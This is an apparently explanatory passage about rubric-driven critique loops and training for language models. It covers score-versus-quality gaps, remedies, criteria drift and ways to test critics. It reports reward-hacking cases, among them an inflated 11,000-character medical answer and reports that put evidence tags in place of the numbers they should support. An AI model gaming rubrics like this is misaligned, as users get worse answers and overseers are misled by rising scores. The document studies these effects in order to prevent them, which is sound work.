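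*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger gap in medicine. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the usual kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100. On separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether an answer was right for the patient, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

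The effect varied by subject. On a similar measure, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges with no rubric also almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved, so nobody can assume that a rubric for documents will have the same effect as one for medical advice.

### Why the score and the quality part

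Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to what the rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of it to the weighted sum, which let an answer make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. The researchers kept every criterion word for word but gave credit for a group of related criteria only if the answer met all of them. This raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's 54.1.

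The explanations are compatible, since two-thirds of the loss remained and missing criteria could account for some of it. A critique loop that requires a pass on every criterion avoids the weakness of the weighted sum, but it doesn't protect qualities that have no criterion.

Even a listed quality can suffer if the rubric gives it little weight. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat answers into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style. As the total score rose, the score on the few criteria about conciseness fell steadily. Their remedy has a model's answers compete separately within each group. If $r_{i,d}$ is answer $i$'s score in group $d$, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score across the answers to the same question, the answer's combined score is essentially

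$$R_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{r_{i,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

where $D$ is the number of groups that the question's rubric covers. Every group then has the same influence, however many criteria it contains. On Arena-Hard, a separate test of chat answers, the average late in training rose from 67.4 to 72.5. The total rubric score was almost the same with and without the remedy, so a developer who watched only that score couldn't have told which model was better.

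The damage also took different amounts of time to appear. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored a model every 20 steps with the training judge and with a stronger one. In medicine, both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. The effort example follows the same pattern when it starts with too much effort on clarity. But in the medical experiment with the physicians' criteria, more than half the decline came in the first 50 steps, so stopping early doesn't always prevent the damage.

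The table compares several remedies. The three medicine rows can be compared with each other because they all use the physicians' score, but the science and chat rows each use a different measure.

| Change to the training | Study and subject | Usual training | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore about half the criteria at random at each step | Yang and colleagues, science | 50.4 | 57.4 |
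| Give every group of criteria equal influence | Xia and colleagues, chat | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| Give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of it and avoids a stated failure | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Give one mark for the whole list of criteria | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| Halve the maximum length of an answer | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | 26.0 | 27.1 |

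Most of these changes helped, but they didn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues' model still lost 16.4 points from its peak in science, compared with 21.5 under the usual training. The best medical result stayed well below the untrained model's 54.1. The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's, but shorter answers barely helped, so length was not the main cause. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored the physicians' score only when it was so strong that the model stopped learning. Xia and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since even the usual training left the model above its starting score of 61.8.

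All these remedies leave the rubric's content largely unchanged. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs a rubric's defects before training, which requires a way to find what the rubric is missing.

### Rules about what must not happen

A loop's author can add criteria for what the output must not contain or do. For the fast-charging brief, a maximum length would have been enough, and a script could have checked it. The actual rubric does contain some prohibitions. For example, the grader must not accept a copy of a web page in place of the page the brief cites.

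Breaking a prohibition should fail the output rather than deduct points, because the actor can make up for a deduction elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this on answers from the untrained model. When the researchers added a risky medical test that the patient didn't need, the usual score hardly changed, because no criterion forbade it. When each group of criteria had a stated failure attached, the same addition lowered the score by 5.8 points. But in training, removing the stated failures lowered the physicians' score only from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

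Prohibitions can't cover everything, because listing what a report should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Each prohibition also gives the critic another chance to reject a good draft. Prohibitions are most useful for serious harms, or for harms that the other criteria make likely. For instance, a rubric that requires many facts should probably also include a length limit and a check that the facts are true.

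An author can also restrict what the actor changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in the score is a real gain if the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged and its proxy values the listed attributes correctly. An author can approximate this by instructing the actor to edit only the passages the critic flagged and using a script to report any other changes. But this won't protect every quality. For example, a new paragraph makes a report longer even if the actor changes nothing else.

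### An open question about other faults

The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study noticed the loss of quality once they no longer had the rubric. Similarly, after a loop's last round, the harness can give a fresh critic the first and last drafts, unlabeled and without the rubric, and ask which better serves the user's purpose. The actor wrote both drafts, so a critic's preference for text like its own should matter less than when the critic compares different models' work.

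The answer may depend heavily on the critic. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model's science answers in 1% of comparisons, and another in 90%. A single critic's preference is therefore a good reason for a person to look at the drafts, but not enough to reject the final one automatically.

A critic could also answer a broader question, "What else is wrong with this draft?" The answer may reveal a fault nobody anticipated, but critics can nearly always find something to criticize. Asking the question also conflicts with Anthropic's advice to tell the grader what to ignore. The loop's author can resolve this by keeping the answer out of the verdict and sending it to whoever maintains the rubric.

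Xia and colleagues have some evidence for asking only about what the criteria miss. In chat, they took the score from a model trained to predict people's general preferences, removed the part that the rubric scores already explained, and added the rest to the rubric scores. They report that this worked better than using either score alone or adding the two in full. In a loop, the equivalent would be to ask the critic to report only faults that no existing criterion covers.

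### Checks that the actor never sees

The physicians' criteria revealed the damage in medicine because the model had not trained on them. A developer can test a loop the same way by running a few checks on the final output and keeping their results from the actor. If drafts increasingly pass the visible criteria but do worse on the hidden ones, the visible criteria are probably leading the actor to make the drafts worse.

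Checks for qualities the criteria leave out have to stay hidden from the actor. If the harness sends the actor their results, the actor can revise to satisfy them, and they become ordinary criteria. Using a hidden check to choose the best of several drafts also weakens the check, though less, because the actor still isn't told what it measures.

The *RefineBench* experiment showed that an actor does much better when it knows the standard, so hiding criteria can make its output worse. The user's requirements should therefore stay visible, and the hidden checks should test for side effects, such as the loss of important facts between the first draft and the last.

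### Fewer rounds and human samples

Limiting the loop to a few rounds reduces the pressure on omitted qualities. In the effort example, moving one unit away from an even split does little harm, but moving three does a lot. The people in Pan and colleagues' experiment also saw little improvement in GPT-3.5's essays after the first round, except in grammar. The harness should still save every draft, since a middle one may be the best.

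Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest another reason to stop early. In their model, a person can regularly replace the proxy with one that covers whatever now matters most. If the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between replacements, each step improves true utility until no attribute matters more than the others. For a critique loop, this means running two or three rounds, letting someone read the result, and updating the criteria before running it again. That is practical for an important report but too slow for thousands of routine ones.

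For routine work, a person can read a random sample of the outputs that passed. If revision harms an omitted quality in a share $h$ of them, the chance that a sample of $n$ outputs includes at least one such case is

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

A random sample of twenty outputs has an 88% chance of including a problem that affects one output in ten, but only an 18% chance of including one that affects one in a hundred. Small samples will therefore usually include common side effects but miss most rare ones, so a rare but potentially serious harm needs its own criterion or a person's approval every time.

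The reader should judge the output before looking at the rubric, since the rubric draws attention to the qualities it lists. Comparing the first draft with the last also helps. If a fault appears in both, the loop failed to check for it, and a new criterion may be enough. If it appears only in the last draft, the actor introduced it while revising, and the rubric's author should also check which of the critic's comments led to the change.

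## How are the criteria themselves written, tested and revised?

Anthropic's guide to Outcomes assumes that people can write down most of their feedback before an agent starts work. When Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people try something similar for *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), most changed their criteria once they began reading outputs.

The nine participants were software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants who had all built software around language models. They had up to 40 minutes to create automatic checks for GPT-3.5's outputs while thinking aloud. GPT-3.5 had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written one sentence about each person or thing.

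EvalGen is a program that has GPT-4 read the task and suggest criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. A model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a model critic. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that best matches those marks.

Five participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any output in which an extracted name wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that *most* of the names be proper nouns. On two occasions, one of them also marked outputs as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, despite no longer thinking the outputs were bad.

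Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. Their study is too limited to establish this, since it had nine people working for 40 minutes on a task that mostly wasn't their own. Some of the drift may have come from people getting to know the task, and an editor who has enforced the same style guide for ten years would probably change their criteria less. But a later study, described below, also found drift among dietitians and mathematics teachers judging work in their own fields.

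A skill file stays the same when its author's standard changes, so the critic may keep enforcing a rule the author has abandoned. One participant thought the program should make everyone look at twenty examples first, which is sensible advice for a skill's author too. The author can have the actor write twenty drafts without a critic, mark them, and then write the rubric. If a criterion changes later, the author has to recheck the old marks, because some of them will follow the old rule.

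Relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" could correct a rule that was too strict, or it could lower the standard to what the model can manage. If the names go into a database, one wrong entry may cause trouble, but someone skimming a list might not care. The author should decide based on how people will use the output, not on how often the model fails.

### Where criteria come from

Corrections people have already made are a good source of criteria. SPADE, an earlier program that Shankar and colleagues used for comparison, writes checks from the history of changes to a prompt. If someone added "do not extract hashtags" to the fifth version of a prompt, they had probably just seen a hashtag in an output, and a check can look for hashtags in later outputs.

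The history doesn't show which corrections still matter. Shankar and colleagues ran SPADE and EvalGen on product descriptions and on information extracted from medical calls, and chose the criteria for EvalGen themselves.

| Task and program | Checks | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions, SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |
| Product descriptions, EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
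| Medical calls, SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical calls, EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |

One of SPADE's checks tried to detect negative product descriptions by searching for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", which is an explicit criterion but a poor test. Having a person choose the criteria gave fewer checks on both tasks and better results on one. Still, neither set would work well in a critique loop, because the loop would pass two-thirds of the bad medical outputs and send back about twenty of the 51 good product descriptions.

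Criteria can also come from a known good example. The person writing the criteria lists what makes a successful report work and turns each point into a requirement, much as *RefineBench* built checklists from reference answers. However, accidental features of the example may become rules. For example, a good report may have four sections only because its subject had four parts. An easy test is to run the critic on a second good report that looks quite different, since any criterion that the second report fails is either wrong or needs a better explanation.

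### Experts, ordinary users and models

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared criteria written by experts, lay people and language models. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, and the lay people were ten users of such services. Each person wrote criteria for three prompts in one of the two fields, then revised them after reading three model answers to each prompt. Five language models did the same.

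For a prompt about choosing a breakfast cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for both fibre and protein. A user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. GPT-4o asked for a "detailed assessment" of the added sugars. The dietitian's criterion is much more explicit than GPT-4o's and contains knowledge that wasn't in the prompt. Users paid more attention than the other groups to plain language and layout, which an expert can easily overlook.

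After reading the answers, experts added criteria in response to errors and users added criteria in response to gaps, but the models did neither. All three groups also began writing criteria about features the answers already had, so their lists became more alike. Reading outputs can therefore narrow a rubric as well as improve it. Writing a few criteria before looking at any drafts, and more afterwards, gives some protection against this narrowing.

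These models are old, and Szymanski and colleagues gave them short, simple instructions. The study also compared the content of the criteria, not how accurately a critic could judge with them. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) tested rubrics generated with a more elaborate prompt by having five experts rate rubrics for 60 agent tasks on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Who wrote the rubric | Relevance | Lack of overlap | Completeness |
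|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody for this task (helpfulness, safety and fluency) | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| A person, for the whole field | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| An expert, for this task | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| A model, for this task | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The model's rubrics came close to the experts' and were better than a person's general template for the field. The largest gap was in completeness, because the model sometimes left out unusual difficulties, such as websites that limit how many requests an agent can send. Someone who has watched agents fail at the task would know to include these. It therefore makes sense for a model to write the first version and an expert to add what is missing. Eight of the nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study liked starting from a model's suggestions, and one said the suggestions relieved writer's block.

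### Testing the critic

A rubric that looks good may still lead to bad verdicts, which a developer can detect by comparing the critic's verdicts with a person's. For example, the developer could collect 60 drafts and mark each one against each criterion without seeing the critic's verdicts. Marking one criterion at a time takes longer than giving each draft a single mark, but three of the participants who used EvalGen found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind at once.

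The developer then runs the critic on the same drafts and counts two kinds of error: false fails, where the critic rejects a draft that meets the criterion, and false passes, where it accepts a draft that doesn't. In this invented example, the percentage beside each false fail is out of all drafts that meet the criterion, and the percentage beside each false pass is out of all drafts that don't.

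| Criterion | Drafts that meet it | Drafts that fail it | False fails | False passes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every required section is present | 50 | 10 | 1 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 98% |
| Terminology is consistent | 40 | 20 | 8 (20%) | 2 (10%) | 83% |
| The sources support the claims | 48 | 12 | 1 (2%) | 7 (58%) | 87% |

Agreement makes the terminology criterion look like the worst of the three. But the critic catches 18 of the 20 drafts with inconsistent terms, whereas it accepts more than half of those with unsupported claims. Agreement hides this because most drafts have no unsupported claims. If a share $p$ of drafts meets a criterion, and the critic passes a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

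$$\text{agreement} = ps + (1-p)(1-f)$$

When $p$, the share of drafts that meet a criterion, is close to 1, the false-pass rate $f$ hardly affects how often the critic agrees with the developer. If $p$ is 95%, a critic that passes every draft will agree with the developer 95% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch found 87% agreement on factual accuracy for Gemini 3 Flash on artificial conversations, but the model had the same weakness. It wrongly rejected only two of the 72 accurate answers but passed 11 of the 28 inaccurate ones, or 39%. On response length, it recognised 14 of the 20 answers that were too short but only two of the 14 that were too long.

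Next, the developer reads the disagreements. Some will be the critic's mistakes, some will be the developer's, and others will come from a criterion that allows both verdicts. When Rao and Callison-Burch had half of the conversations labelled a second time, Cohen's kappa for factual accuracy was only 0.62. Many of the disagreements were about whether leaving out a fact counts as an inaccuracy. A critic can't judge such cases reliably until the developer specifies in the criterion whether omissions count.

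In the invented example, the seven false passes might all be drafts that cite a relevant page which never makes the claim. The developer could rewrite the criterion like this:

> For each cited claim, copy the sentence from the source that states it. If there is no such sentence, the draft fails.

As in *SkillCoach*, the new wording needs to be tested on drafts that were not used to write it, because it may fit only the seven mistakes that prompted it. Suppose 45 of 60 new drafts meet the criterion and 15 don't, and the critic wrongly fails three of the 45 and wrongly passes three of the 15. Agreement rises only from 87% to 90%, but the false-pass rate falls from 58% to 20%. The false-fail rate rises from 2% to 7%, which is probably a good trade-off if unsupported claims do real harm.

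Those percentages are very uncertain. With three false passes in 15, the true false-pass rate could plausibly be from 4% to 48%. Even the perfect result for missing sections is weak evidence, since a critic that misses 26% of such drafts would catch all ten about one time in twenty. A developer who wanted to rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence would need the critic to catch 59 out of 59. Failing drafts are therefore more valuable than passing ones in a test set, and a developer may have to collect them on purpose. The set should also include drafts from later rounds.

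The new drafts become less useful as a test each time the developer uses them to choose between wordings of the criteria, so it helps to keep some labelled drafts aside until the end. Changing the critic or actor model is another reason to rerun the test.

### When the criterion is wrong

A critic can apply a criterion correctly and still reject good work if the criterion itself is faulty. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks in which agents fix bugs in real software, and found tests that reject correct solutions or are otherwise broken. Because these tests are deterministic, rerunning them gives the same wrong result.

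Someone who works from one known solution could write such a test by accident, requiring an exact function name or error message wording that the task doesn't mention. In a critique loop, the actor would then change a correct program to match the hidden detail, or use up its rounds trying to work out what the test requires.

Comparing the critic with a person won't reveal this kind of error if the person also follows the criterion to the letter. The developer should therefore also ask, separately from the criteria, whether they would be happy to use each draft. A usable draft that fails a criterion suggests that the criterion is too strict or wrong, and a missing criterion is suggested when a draft passes everything but isn't good enough to use.

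### Using the rubric to revise the skill

Once a rubric works, it can also improve the skill's instructions, so that the actor makes fewer mistakes in its first draft. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with a skill for reviewing scientific papers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reviewed ten papers, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the reviews against ten yes-or-no criteria. The reviews scored 0.17 out of 1 without a skill and 0.47 with a skill of one vague line.

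Gemini then received the failed criteria with explanations and rewrote the skill once. The table gives the scores before and after the rewrite, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column comes from a second test that used new reviews and a different grader.

| Skill | Gemini 3 Flash as grader | GPT-5.4 mini as grader |
|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 (0.44–0.51) | 0.58 (0.52–0.63) |
| The same skill after one revision | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) | 0.74 (0.69–0.78) |
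| An expert's version | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 0.78 (0.74–0.83) |

When GPT-5.4 did the rewriting instead, the score was 0.86. The revised skill scored clearly higher than the vague one with both graders. It scored slightly higher than the expert's version with one grader and slightly lower with the other, and the intervals overlap in both cases. The intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if repeated reviews of the same paper were reviews of different papers.

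The test shows that a model can turn failed criteria into instructions that a small model follows well enough to meet those criteria. This is useful because the revised skill needs no extra rounds when someone uses it later. The test doesn't show that the model writes skills as well as an expert, because the revision and the test used the same ten papers and rubric, and the reviser knew which criteria the reviews had failed.

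Although the reviews improved in some ways, the share that met the conciseness criterion fell from 100% to 50%, while all the reviews written with the expert's skill met it. With the revised skill, Llama also made up details in 40% to 60% of its reviews. Someone choosing between the two skills might well prefer the expert's. A better test would use new papers and have experienced reviewers read the results without knowing which skill produced them.

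### Systems that write their own criteria

Some systems go further and create the criteria automatically. They differ most in what connects the criteria to human judgement.

| System | Where the criteria come from | What connects them to human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| EvalGen | A model suggests them and the user edits them | The user's marks on a sample of outputs |
| AdaRubric | A model writes them from a description of the task | Nothing during the writing, but people's ratings test the scores afterwards |
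| ARCO | A model writes them for each step and learns during training | The known right answer to each question |
| Double Ratchet | A model builds small fault detectors from failures | Ten labelled outputs, plus tests on a separate set |

AdaRubric, Ding's system, produced the model-written rubrics that the five experts rated. For each type of task, a model writes five criteria, each with a weight and descriptions of five score levels. A critic then scores every step of an agent's run on every criterion. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, these scores had a correlation of 0.79 with people's judgements, compared with 0.64 when GPT-4 judged without a rubric.

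Part of that 0.15 gain came from extra model calls and from filtering. A critic that used a general rubric but made as many model calls as AdaRubric reached a correlation of 0.68. AdaRubric's best result also relies on a filter that removes runs with a low score on any one quality, which kept only 61.5% of the data. Ding reports correlations between 0.71 and 0.75 without the filter. The advantage of a rubric written for the task may therefore be only 0.03 to 0.07.

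Ding recommends using a rubric once its scores are consistent enough across repeated runs. That is a reasonable minimum, but a critic can make the same mistake every time. Of fifty cases examined where AdaRubric disagreed with people, 28% involved unstated conventions of the field. A rubric based only on the task description will tend to omit these conventions, and repeating the run won't add them.

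ARCO's known answers give it a firmer basis, but reports rarely have one right answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed Double Ratchet for that situation (*Who Grades the Grader?*, 2026). It builds a critic out of small detectors, each for one kind of fault, such as a claim without a citation. Most of the detectors are ordinary code. The system starts with five good outputs and five bad ones. A model assigns these labels by comparing the outputs with reference answers, so human judgement enters through the references rather than the labels.

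The system adds detectors for faults it has missed and tries different combinations of them. It scores each combination $e$ as

$$S(e) = A_{\text{dev}}(e)\, A_{\text{train}}(e)^{w} - \lambda\, C(e)$$

where $A_{\text{dev}}$ is agreement with the ten labels, and $A_{\text{train}}$ is agreement with the majority of detectors on a larger set of unlabelled outputs. $C$ is the size of the combination, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are small constants. The second factor discourages combinations that fit the ten examples but behave oddly elsewhere. A further set of outputs, which the system never uses to choose detectors, measures how well the critic works on new cases.

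Zhang and colleagues used the resulting critic to train an agent's skills. They compared the improvement with a baseline, the same method using correct answers or, for reports, the best available rubric. Double Ratchet achieved 106% of the baseline improvement on Python programming, 110% on database queries and 88% on reports.

These figures are weaker evidence about the critic than they seem. On database queries, the critic agreed with the correct verdict only 50% of the time, yet the skills improved just as much. When the researchers removed the safeguards that tie the critic to the ten labels, it passed 94% to 100% of everything it graded for reports, but the skills trained with it still scored about as well. Most of the improvement seems to have come from practice and error messages. An agent's improvement therefore doesn't show that its critic is accurate, and developers need to test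 the critic separately.

The reports also show how an automatic rubric can go wrong. The rubric gave credit for tags that linked statements to evidence, and training led the skills to put the tag *in place of* the number it was supposed to support. At the worst point, about 30% of tags had no number beside them. The rubric score rose, but a stronger model that compared the new reports with those from before training chose the old ones in 88% of the pairs where it had a clear preference.

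Zhang and colleagues added a detector for missing numbers and rewrote the feedback, which reduced the share of empty tags to about 1%. The judge still preferred the old reports. In its explanations, it objected to the tags themselves, although the task required them. The researchers then described the required format in the judge's instructions and had it compare the same reports again. The table gives the percentage of clear preferences that went to the new reports.

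| Reports | Judge with general instructions | Judge that knew the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

The first judge would have led a developer to abandon a repair that worked. But rewriting a judge's instructions after an unwelcome result is risky, because developers can keep doing it until they get the result they want. In this case the new instructions state a real requirement and apply equally to both sets of reports, so the rise from 51.5% to 77.0% is fairly convincing. The judge was still a Claude model, like the one that wrote the reports, and the reports' readers might disagree with it.
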